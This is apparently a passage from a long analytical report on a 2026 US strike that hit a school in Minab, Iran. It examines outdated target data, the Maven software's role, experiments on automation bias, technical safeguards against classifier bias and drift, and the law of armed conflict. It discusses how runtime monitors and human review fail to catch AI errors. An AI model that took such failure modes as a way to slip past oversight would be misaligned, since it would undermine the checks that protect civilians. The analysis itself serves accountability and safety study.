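The school is on the same block as buildings of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps Navy. The New York Times (2026) determined from satellite images that a fence separating the building from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. Nearby watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a summary in a partisan newsletter, a later Bloomberg investigation found that the walls and entrances were finished by 2017 at the latest. It also describes a 2018 image that shows a football pitch and playground markings. It is unclear when the school opened.

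In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises. The building came up for review several times, but nobody updated its record. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Earlier, in Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old.

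The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which oversees the database, had long given Iran's navy a lower priority than Iran's missiles, China and North Korea. Its data still labelled the building a military target when officers at US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, used the data to create the coordinates for the strike. Officers are supposed to check older DIA data against satellite imagery, but the imagery used for Minab was reportedly seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, a year after the image with the playground markings, and a close look might have shown that the building was already a school.

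### The approval and the strike

The base in Minab would have been a "deliberate" target, a fixed site that planners choose well in advance. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), a Semafor report, describes the usual procedure for such sites. Central Command maintains a target list compiled over decades, which military lawyers scrutinise. Reviewers recheck each target in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can have computer vision software compare old and new images pixel by pixel, but it is unclear whether anyone requested this for Minab.

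Another procedure, target vetting, is optional and checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign, but it is also unclear whether Central Command used it.

Cohen's July 2026 CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, describes warnings in the databases that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", as they rushed to provide targets at the start of the war. The Pentagon had also cut its civilian-protection staff by about 90 per cent, according to Bloomberg's investigation, and Central Command's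 team had shrunk from ten people to one. No civilian-protection official reviewed the Minab site.

The missiles struck between 10.30 and 11.30 a.m., during the school week. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the base, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). Two munitions hit the school a short time apart, the first on the lower floor and the second on the upper floor, where children had moved. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and that no missile had gone astray. The school was therefore a false positive, a building that planners targeted after misidentifying it.

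Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) adds that the Americans relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Other coverage of the mission's report leaves this out. If it is correct, the old label explains only part of the decision, because planners also had a recent but insufficiently verified reason to strike.

AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* notes that there has been no final count of the dead. The table adds two figures from a newsletter, Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026).

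| Deaths | Children among them | Origin of the figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 182 | 168 | Iranian state media | Cohen |
| At least 175 | Most | Iranian officials | The New York Times |
| 168 | Most | Iranian state media | AP |
| 157 | 123 | Independent investigators | Shalev |
| 156 | 120 | Minab's prosecutor | Shalev |
| At least 156 | Most | UN mission | YAC News |

Cohen gives 168 children and 14 adults, while AP gives 168 as the total, so one of them has probably misread the Iranian reports. The prosecutor's figure is broken down by category, but the categories in Shalev's version add up to 155. The later counts are lower and close to one another, so a total in the high 150s is more likely than the early figure of 175.

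### What the inquiries have found and published

*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that an initial military investigation had found by 5 March that American forces were likely responsible. President Trump nevertheless blamed Iran at first. An officer from outside Central Command led a separate inquiry and reportedly submitted a first version of the findings in April. On 19 May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

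Central Command then held on to the findings. Cohen's sources complained that leaders had not ordered the third stage of the standard damage assessment, in which DIA analysts normally review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. An American official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that stage, and that the failures went back years and needed further examination. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the almost finished document would not be published until after 3 November at the earliest. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it since.

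In its September report, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, and no evidence of military use of the school. In its view, the Americans knew of "a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", so their failure to update the intelligence went beyond negligence. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the mission considered the school clearly identifiable. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings, but in the statements AP quotes, they attack the Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, and do not address the evidence about the building.

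### Five accounts of AI's role

The published accounts draw on different sources and came out at different stages of the inquiry. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays Bloomberg's claim that Maven recommended the site.

| Account | Who supplied it | Main cause | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times, March | People briefed on the preliminary findings | Old data that nobody double-checked | Unlikely to have caused the error |
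| Albergotti, March | Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign | Analysts missed changes in the images and public information | Might have caught the error |
| Klare | Central Command's preliminary assessment | Maps that did not show the conversion | Site was on an AI-generated list without adequate supervision |
| Cohen, July | Unnamed sources familiar with the matter | Commanders bypassed warnings about old data | None described |
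| Bloomberg, September | Officials involved in the unreleased review | Old intelligence, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI | Recommended the site; staff expected it to flag old data |

All five trace the error back to out-of-date information. So did the Washington Post, in a March story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that called an intelligence error on the target list the probable cause. No account describes a vision model mistaking the school for a barracks. The accounts differ on what happened between the old record and the launch.

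Albergotti's sources mostly explained how American targeting normally works, and he published while investigators were still examining whether software was to blame. Bloomberg's sources were better placed to know because they took part in the review. But they are also anonymous, and without the document outsiders can't tell how much weight the reviewers gave each cause. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon "blames AI" overstates the findings, which list AI alongside old intelligence and missing staff.

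The word "recommended" is also ambiguous. Maven might have put forward the site unprompted, returned it when a planner asked for naval targets, or moved it up a list that people had already drawn up. Pentagon officials maintain that Maven does not select targets independently, which is compatible with all three. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision. He is probably right, but the software could still have contributed earlier.

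The most specific allegation, reported by Bloomberg, is that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, and it did not. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If both accounts are right, this would be interpretation bias, because the staff took the absence of a flag to mean that the record was sound when the software had not checked it.

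This is hard to reconcile with Cohen's report, in which the databases did contain warnings about the age of the intelligence. Perhaps the people working in Maven never saw those warnings, or perhaps senior commanders saw them and their subordinates did not. Better software might have prevented a warning from being lost between two systems, but it would have done much less to stop commanders who had read the warning and gone ahead.

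Albergotti's claim that AI might have prevented the strike is plausible for some kinds of AI. A program that compared images from 2013 and 2026 could have detected the new walls and entrances, and a simple search could have found the school in Iranian business listings. But nobody is known to have run such a check, and Maven, which was in use at the time, did not prevent the strike.

### How software passes on an old label

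A target record holds a location and a label, and it should also hold the date when someone last confirmed the label. Software that ranks sites by military importance may use only the location and the label. Unless its developers make it use the date too, it would give the same rank to a building confirmed as naval last month and one last confirmed as naval in 2013.

For software that works only from records, this is a concept shift, as with the barracks that became a clinic. The Minab building, unlike the clinic, looked considerably different from above once it was a school, so an image-based program had visible evidence of the change. A ranking program had only the record, which was older but otherwise unchanged.

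Out-of-date labels on a target list can cause only false positives, where a civilian building is mistaken for a military target. This is because the list contains only sites labelled as military. A civilian building that becomes a command post causes a false negative, but its old civilian label keeps it off the list.

Faster planning can let more of these errors through, even if the software adds none of its own. Defense One (2026) reports that planning staff convert the target database into a war plan, from which operations staff produce orders for combat units. Maven shortens at least some of these stages, and Cooper has said that AI lets planners do hours or days of work in seconds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 0.5 per cent of listed sites pass into civilian use each year and nobody updates the records. After ten years, about 5 per cent of the labels are wrong. If planners approve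 100 sites a day and their checks catch 90 per cent of the wrong labels, one wrongly labelled site gets through every two days. If they approve 1,000 sites a day and have time to catch only half of the wrong labels, 25 get through each day. That is 50 times as many, because planners approve ten times as many sites and miss five times the share of wrong labels.

Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues, in legal terms, that AI can amplify existing failures even when it didn't create the faulty intelligence. Defense One likewise concludes that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate it. The calculation supports this as a general risk, but it can't show that speed was decisive at Minab, where the wrong label had survived several unhurried reviews in the years before the war.

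### Bias, drift or ordinary intelligence failure?

SIPRI's narrow definition of bias requires systemic unfairness to certain individuals or groups, and nothing published so far shows that the strike met it. Investigators would need evidence that structural inequality causes records on some communities or kinds of civilian building to go out of date more often than others. The DIA gave Iran's navy low priority, but that is a difference in attention to a type of military site, not to a group of people.

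Under the neutral definition, the standard is the building's actual use, and one wrong record is an error rather than a bias. But the list would be biased if nobody routinely rechecked old entries, because it would systematically contain too many former military sites, especially in categories that analysts neglect. Any software that treats the list's labels as true would share that bias. It would be training data bias only if developers also trained a model on those labels, and no account of Minab describes that.

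Drift fits this case most closely, because Central Command was using the database for its intended purpose, in a region the database was meant to cover, and the world had changed since the entry was made. The fit is imperfect because the changes were finished about nine years before the strike and an analyst had noticed them. Monitoring, the usual remedy for drift, worked once, in 2019, but the result went into the wrong tool.

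The Minab strike was also a familiar kind of intelligence failure. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA supplied targeting data based on outdated maps, and an American airstrike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese citizens. Military planners had assumed that the agency had verified the site. George Tenet, then the agency's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because its staff were spread thin. That mistake didn't require a language model or a ranking program, so the Minab strike could have happened without Maven.

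Calling Minab an intelligence failure therefore describes where the error began, but not whether software made it harder to stop. Maven's logs could help settle that. They should show whether the program proposed the site before any person entered it, how it ranked the site, and whether the age warning appeared on the approving officer's screen. The time each reviewer spent on the file would matter too. Investigators could also check the first day's other targets for outdated labels. If many had them, the problem was in the list, and if only Minab did, bad luck would explain more of the error. A comparison with an earlier, slower campaign would help show whether planners working without Maven caught more outdated labels.

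### Central Command's changes and the case for and against them

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises another Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts determine whether a building is in military or civilian use. Central Command also uses more open-source intelligence to better understand civilian activity, and it has tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

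The argument for these changes is that so much evidence of the school was available. Its painted walls were visible from space and it appeared in public listings, so a program that compared each target with recent images and online maps would have had several chances to flag the site. Software can check every entry on a list this way, which a depleted staff can't. If 50 of 1,000 listed sites had outdated military labels, and the new check flagged 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest, it would flag 45 outdated entries and 95 sound ones. Analysts would then have 140 sites to examine closely instead of 1,000, though 5 former military sites would still go unflagged.

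Those 5 illustrate one objection, which is that staff who believe the software has checked everything may look less carefully at the sites it does not flag. Bloomberg's sources described this kind of misplaced confidence at Minab. The 95 false alarms are also a problem, because officers who find that two flags in three are mistaken may start to dismiss the flags. These numbers are invented, and Central Command has not published real ones, so it is impossible to say how serious either problem is.

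Open-source checks would probably also work unevenly. A city school with a website and reviews is easy to find online, while a village clinic or a building that took in displaced families last week may not appear at all. If the software treats a lack of online evidence as a sign of military use, or even as neutral, a check meant to protect civilians would introduce a new bias between groups by giving the least documented civilians the least protection.

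Maven still can't correct the authoritative database. If an analyst rejects a target because of a flag but nobody changes its record, the next planner and any other program that uses the same data will still get the old label. Linking the 2019 analyst's tool to the database would address this more directly than adding another layer of AI. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, thinks staffing is also part of the problem. He told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find anyone to fill the posts.

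The most serious objection to Maven's new flags comes from Cohen's report. If commanders bypassed warnings about old data in February because they wanted targets quickly, they could bypass the flags for the same reason. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) covers a September hearing at which witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions. A rule blocking any strike on a site with an expired record until somebody has checked a current image would be harder to ignore than a flag, but it would also slow the opening of a campaign, when commanders most want speed.

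## Experiments on human review and technical safeguards

The flags that Central Command added to Maven after Minab can protect a school only if an officer heeds them, and an officer can correct the software only if they have some way to tell that it is wrong. Researchers have mostly tested human review and technical safeguards separately. Some experiments measure how often users accept bad advice, while others measure whether a program can detect the conditions in which it is likely to fail.

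### Do people follow wrong advice?

*What is Human in Judgment?* reports the experiment closest to a targeting decision among those that separate good advice from bad. It compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, tested in 2025, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, including the United States, who did the same task in 2022. To match the cadets, the researchers kept only members of the public who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

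Participants judged whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary, using the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds and some features hidden. After most answers, they received a second opinion and could change their answers. The researchers randomly varied whether the opinion came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether this adviser had undergone extensive testing or was still in testing, and whether the opinion was correct.

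The table covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Chance of following AI advice when it was wrong, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

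The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice. After adjustment for AI background, trust in AI, practice score, age and sex, the two groups' margins of error do not overlap (4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets, 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public).

The last row probably exaggerates how much more often both groups rejected good advice than accepted bad advice. The percentages for cadets come from 516 rounds, close to the total of about 524 easy rounds in which cadets should have received AI advice. They therefore seem to include rounds in which the advice confirmed a correct first answer. A cadet who kept that answer would count as rejecting the advice. The paper acknowledges that its measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer.

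Operators can cause deaths by rejecting a system's correct output. *What is Human in Judgment?* gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

The paper suggests that military training and education about AI explain the cadets' better results, but does not claim to prove it. The cadets did respond to the right information, changing their answers almost twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested, while testing made almost no difference to the public. However, the public's practice score of 52 per cent is about what guessing would produce, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores corrects for only part of that difference.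 The two surveys were also three years apart, and ChatGPT appeared in between.

The public's answers came from an earlier experiment on 9,000 adults, which Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Reliance on the algorithm rose and then fell with people's background in AI, a measure combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background changed their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among those with some background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to the overconfidence that comes with a little knowledge. However, the figures include changed answers whether the advice was right or wrong, so they measure reliance rather than error.

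The West Point results give little support to the idea that knowing about AI protects people from following wrong advice. The cadets scored much higher on AI background, but in the adjusted comparison, AI background had no significant effect on whether someone followed wrong advice. That analysis tested only for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a curve like the earlier one.

### Experiments closer to a decision to fire

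*Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a replica of real targeting software. Its two experiments, with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, found strong evidence of algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap was widest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

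This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically defer to a machine. But extra detail that makes people approve the software's strike recommendations as readily as a colleague's will improve decisions only if the recommendations are sound. Shereshevsky also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

Labels on a video screen had no significant effect on Australian officer cadets. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, had 54 cadets choose whether to shoot or hold fire while watching clips in which a stranger appeared near a soldier and produced a weapon or a harmless object. The labels were correct, wrong or absent. A second group of 27 watched blurred versions.

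Most worryingly, the cadets often misjudged what they saw even in the clear clips. The researchers' model gives a 94 per cent chance of a correct decision if a person in military clothing carried a rifle, but only 32 per cent if the person carried an unusually shaped camera. This means about two in three cadets would have shot someone holding a camera. In the blurred clips, the chance of a correct decision about the camera fell to 20 per cent. Accurate labels did not noticeably help, perhaps because many participants stopped trusting the labels after spotting the first mistake.

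The second group was too small to rule out an effect. For the person with the rifle, the estimated chance of a correct decision in the blurred clips was 87 per cent with a wrong label and 70 per cent with no label, and even that gap was not statistically significant.

### Why a targeting cell may behave differently

The West Point task had a time limit, but the whole survey took a median of 12 minutes. Participants were not tired, no lives were at stake, and no superior was pressing them for more targets. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report that some of their participants felt no urgency, and suspect that this left them more time to rely on their own judgement. Real stakes might make an officer more careful, as heavy collateral damage did in the Israeli experiment, or more willing to shift some of the responsibility to the machine.

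Half the advice in the West Point experiment was wrong by design, as were half the labels in the Australian clips. A system that armed forces adopt should be right far more often, so its users would have fewer reminders to check its advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review that found more automation bias when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. These experiments may therefore underestimate how readily people would accept a rare mistake after weeks of good advice.

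These experiments also test individual habits, but an organisation can impose habits of its own. In the brief checks that Israeli officers described in Gaza, the problem was reportedly that reviewers had permission to skip the evidence. A cadet who resists bad advice in a survey could still follow a procedure that allows only 20 seconds for each name.

### What a reviewer cannot see

Participants in the aircraft task had the picture and the guide on the screen, so they had evidence that did not come from the algorithm. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes a similar case, in which software flags an unarmed person as a threat and a reviewer watching the video sees no weapon. Human review can catch this kind of training data bias.

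The reviewer is in a much worse position if they can see only the material the system used. Suppose software gives a rescue worker a high score because of calls to known militants. The calls in the file are real, and they look incriminating to the reviewer for the same reason that they raised the score. Nothing in the file shows that other rescue workers make the same calls, or that developers had labelled some of those workers as militants. To find the skew, the reviewer would need outside information, such as a staff list from the ambulance service or error rates for rescue workers as a group.

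Adding reviewers may achieve little if they all read the same material. Suppose software wrongly flags 100 people and a reviewer with an independent source catches 80 per cent of the mistakes, leaving 20. A second reviewer with another independent source and the same success rate would leave 4. But if the second reviewer reads the same material as the first, whatever misled the first will probably mislead the second, and most of the 20 will stay on the list. SIPRI therefore recommends several layers of verification that include cross-checking with other sources.

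Reviewing flagged items cannot reveal what the software left out. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, argues that AI-enabled workflows determine which options reach a commander. A missed civilian never appears on the list, so the reviewer has nothing to approve or reject. The West Point experiment could not test this type of error because participants never had to notice anything unprompted.

### What the technical safeguards need

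Technical safeguards can examine far more cases than a reviewer can, but most depend on information that is scarce in war.

| Safeguard | Source of bias it addresses | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs | Context transfer, and drift that changes how things look | A stored sample of the training data |
| Recalibrating scores | Overconfidence after transfer or drift | Labelled examples from the new place |
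| Adding or reweighting data | Training data bias; neglect of rare classes | Examples of whatever was missing |
| Testing by group and region | Uneven errors, whatever their source | Enough labelled examples of every group |
| Monitoring after deployment | Drift | Regular checks of what flagged objects really were |
| Retraining | Drift and training data bias | New labels that do not come from the system itself |

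None of these corrects a definition of "militant" that commanders have deliberately drawn too widely, and none stops a user from misreading a score.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A program that detects unfamiliar inputs compares each new image with the training data and flags the image if it differs too much. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, using radar images of military vehicles from the SAMPLE and MSTAR datasets. Most of the researchers work at US Navy and Air Force laboratories.

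The researchers trained networks on simulated images with heavy random noise added. Just before classifying an image, such a network reduces it to a list of 256 numbers, and images that it treats alike have similar lists. The alarm measures how far a new image's list is from the nearest list in a reference set of noisy simulated images. The researchers set the threshold so that about 1 per cent of the reference images would exceed it. The table gives the range across four trained copies of the network.

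| Images | Share flagged as unfamiliar | How well the network classified them |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1–2% | Well |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | Well |
| Real, from similar angles | 16–32% | Less well |
| Real, from a much higher angle | 82–96% | Less well |
| Photographs of household objects; pure noise | 100% | Not applicable |

The alarm worked on images unrelated to the task and usually detected the higher angle. But it flagged a large share of the clean simulated images, which the network handled well, and let through at least two-thirds of the ordinary real images, on which the network was less reliable. Rainey and colleagues conclude that unfamiliarity cannot be used as a proxy for poor performance. An operator who trusted only the unflagged images would have discarded much of the network's correct output and kept many of its errors.

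The networks in this experiment were small, and a better alarm might reduce the mismatch. Other failures are harder to fix with better engineering. The barracks that became a clinic looks exactly as it did in training, so an alarm has nothing unfamiliar to detect. Hodge and colleagues point out that a model can also fail to learn something that was in its training data, such as a particular traffic sign. That sign will tend to look familiar when compared with the training data.

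Two further gaps matter for targeting. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with landing aircraft by camera, notes that most of these alarms are designed for models that classify whole images, and very few for models that find objects within them. An alarm that checks only the objects a detector has marked will miss a person the detector overlooked. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that common alarms separate familiar from unfamiliar images well but do much worse at telling one kind of unfamiliarity from another. Developers need to know the kind because a correction that assumes targets have become rarer can make matters worse if the real change is a new type of civilian pickup.

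### Recalibrating scores and adding data

To recalibrate a detector, developers take objects from the new location, establish what each one is and group them by the detector's score. They then replace each score with the share of objects in that group that the detector classified correctly. This would have lowered the scores of the Air Force's overconfident missile-detection program, but it would not have made the program's classifications more accurate.

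Recalibration corrects scores only for the conditions in which developers collected the examples. The eye-disease models of D'Amour and colleagues, for example, could match in calibration on familiar cameras but differ on a new one. Recalibration can also hide a bias between groups. Suppose 1,000 vehicles score 0.9 and 900 of these classifications are correct, so the score looks perfectly calibrated. If 100 of the vehicles are of a local make and the detector is right about only 45 of them, it is right about 855 of the other 900, or 95 per cent. Owners of the local make then face 11 times the risk of error at the same score. Developers could recalibrate separately for that make, but only if they already suspected the bias.

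Changing the training data can improve classification. When trained without added noise, the networks of Rainey and colleagues classified between 11 and 26 per cent of the real radar images correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing among the ten classes. With noise, accuracy rose to between 73 and 92 per cent. The researchers suspect that the noise reduced the networks' sensitivity to the background, one of the main faults that earlier tests on MSTAR exposed.

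That is a very large gain, but the researchers chose the amount of noise by checking which level worked best on those same real images. A developer with no real images of an enemy's vehicles could not choose the noise level this way. The best and worst of the 50 networks were also 19 points apart, even though the networks differed only in their random starting values.

Reweighting can only give more influence to examples that developers already have. If a group is missing from the data, someone has to collect more, and SIPRI warns that this can mean more surveillance of the local population. A detector that recognises a minority's dress, dialect and family structures needs records of all three. Those records could protect members of the minority from misclassification, but an army could also use them to find those people.

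### Testing by group and region

Measuring error rates separately for each group can expose a skew, whether it comes from the data, the learning method or the use of a forbidden proxy. Researchers used this method to find that pedestrian detectors missed children nearly twice as often as adults.

*Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) reports that aerial detectors lose accuracy when the geography changes, and that existing test sets cannot isolate the cause. Images in DOTAv2, a widely used set, are concentrated in certain places and periods, so region, season and other conditions vary together. A developer who sees a poor score for one province may not know whether to collect more images of its buildings, its vegetation or its winter conditions.

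The number of examples is a harder constraint. If testers check 100 civilians from one group and the software wrongly flags none of them, the true false-positive rate could still be about 3 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it is below 1 per cent, they would need about 300 civilians with no errors. Four age bands, two sexes, five regions, and day and night make 80 combinations, which would require 24,000 confirmed civilians. In practice, testers will combine groups, and the error rate for a combined group can hide a high rate for a minority within it, just as an overall average does.

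The people who review the output need the same test as the software, because testing only the software would miss any differences in how reviewers judge men and women. In the second set of Australian clips, where the stranger carried a gun or a phone, participants made the correct decision significantly less often about women than about men, in both clear and blurred footage. Most participants were men, and the researchers caution that a more balanced group might have behaved differently.

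### Monitoring when nobody establishes the truth

The simplest form of monitoring checks incoming images for a change in their overall pattern. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives the example of a search-and-rescue drone that meets coastlines unlike those in its training images. Such a drone may have to run the check on board with little computing power, so the study assesses each method's speed as well as its ability to detect the shift. Hodge and colleagues add that developers need a plan for responding to an alert, including immediate action, damage assessment and repair.

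Image monitoring is poorly suited to detecting changes in the population on the ground. SIPRI reports that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16 per cent in peacetime to as much as 30 per cent during a conflict. A wheelchair takes up very little of an aerial image, so the overall pattern may hardly change even as the system misses more civilians.

To measure errors directly, a monitoring team has to know which of the system's outputs were correct. After an air strike, the evidence may be under rubble in territory the attacker does not control, and survivors may have no way to report what happened or reason to believe anyone would listen. The force that carried out the attack also decides whether to investigate. At Barisha, survivors spoke and reporters followed up, but the military and a witness still disagree about who was in the vehicle.

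A system can appear more accurate than it is when most of its strikes are never investigated. Suppose a force strikes 200 targets and 20 of them are civilians. Investigators establish who was hit in 20 randomly chosen cases and find 2 mistakes. If the force counts every unexamined case as correct, it will record an error rate of 1 per cent when the true rate is 10 per cent. Dividing the 2 mistakes by the 20 investigated cases would give the correct rate, though an estimate from so few cases is rough. This calculation also fails if outsiders' complaints determine which strikes are investigated, because the sample is no longer random.

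Strikes also provide no information about the people and vehicles that the system did not flag. A monitoring team would have to identify a random sample of these as well. This takes analysts' time and produces no targets, so a busy headquarters has little incentive to do it.

### Retraining on recent strikes

Retraining can work when the new labels are reliable. Training on newer images recovered more than half of the accuracy lost in the worst-performing region of the *WILDS* satellite task, and Maven's engineers had similarly clear labels for the Russian tank columns in 2022.

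Recent strikes are a much more dangerous source of training data. If developers label everyone a force attacked as a militant, each false positive becomes a training example of a militant. Suppose a force adds 1,000 such records to the training set and 100 of them are wrong, including 60 rescue workers. If the set contains only 40 other rescue workers, all correctly labelled as civilians, then 60 per cent of the rescue workers in it are labelled as militants, even though only 10 per cent of the new records are wrong. The retrained system will tend to give higher scores to people who resemble rescue workers, and if officers act on those scores, the next set of records will contain more of the same mistake.

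The remedy in the police-patrol model, giving less weight to records from heavily watched places, does not help here because the labels themselves are false. A standard test would not expose the problem either if its labels came from the same strikes, because the retrained system would repeat its predecessor's mistakes and score well.

SIPRI describes a related loop in which a system learns from which recommendations users accept and can come to reflect one operator's preferences, including prejudices. Developers can guard against both loops by keeping a separate set of cases labeled from independent evidence and testing each new version of the system on it before release. They need to add new cases regularly, or the set will go out of date.

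### Limits on place, target and time

Since no technical check covers every source of bias, many experts would also restrict where and how forces use these systems. Safety engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions covered by the evidence about a system. Hodge and colleagues stress that safety guarantees do not hold outside this domain. *AI for Military Decision Making*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, similarly recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which forces may use decision support.

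Most of the experts SIPRI consulted favoured two limits on autonomous weapons. One is to keep the weapons out of populated areas, where conditions change too much for any dataset to represent them. The other is to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and never people or buildings whose status depends on behaviour or use. The second limit would remove the hardest classifications, such as whether an armed man is a fighter or a hunter, but it would not protect a farmer beside a tank if the weapon failed to detect him.

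The evidence for these limits is mostly indirect. SIPRI drew on one workshop with 15 participants and five interviews, so its findings are informed opinion, not measurements of harm prevented. Limits on where a system is used have the best support, because experiments repeatedly show that accuracy falls in new surroundings and precision drops sharply where targets are rare. The evidence on drift supports limiting how long a system is used, but doesn't establish whether it needs a new check after a week or a year.

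Limiting the number of targets would help reviewers more directly. Shereshevsky's illustration compares a human-led process that finds 100 targets a year with an AI system that finds 50 a day. If an independent check takes four hours, checking 50 targets takes 200 hours of work a day, or 25 analysts on eight-hour shifts. A headquarters with five analysts could check 10 targets a day properly, or spend less than an hour on each of the 50.

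Of these limits, experiments most clearly support requiring new tests before a change of theatre, provided the tests cover several sites. The wheat detectors did almost as well as before at one unfamiliar site and far worse at another. The tests also have to include the new theatre's civilians and their vehicles, which are missing from radar datasets such as SAMPLE.

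## What the law of armed conflict requires when target classification is biased

The law of armed conflict has no treaty or customary rule on bias, or on retesting software before an army uses it in a new theatre. SIPRI therefore derives armies' obligations to civilians from the general rules that apply to every attack, whatever technology the attacker uses.

Three principles matter most here. Under distinction, attackers may target only combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives such as depots and command posts. They may not attack soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Under proportionality, they may not launch an attack if the civilian harm they should expect is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Under precautions, they must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military,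 choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low, and call off an attack once it becomes clear that it would break either of the other two rules. They must also take constant care to spare civilians during military operations. These duties appear in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions and are also customary law, which binds even parties that never ratified the Protocol.

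The law obliges armies to treat some people differently from others. In a war between states, membership of the enemy's armed forces is enough to make someone a lawful target. In a civil war, nobody has combatant status in the technical sense, so whether someone is a lawful target depends mainly on what they do or on their function in an armed group. A camera can record a uniform but can't record a person's function, so software that looks for fighters without uniforms has to rely on proxies.

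SIPRI applied these principles to invented cases. In February 2025 it brought 15 people from governments, industry, universities, civil society and the International Committee of the Red Cross to Stockholm. They discussed attacks on people, attacks on objects, and software that helps estimate civilian harm. SIPRI also interviewed five experts. This method is good for finding where the law is unclear, but it can't show how often biased software leads to unlawful attacks. Agreement among experts also doesn't settle what the law is. Participants spoke on condition that nobody would attribute their remarks, so readers usually can't tell whether a view came from a government lawyer or a campaigner.

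### A civilian classified as a target

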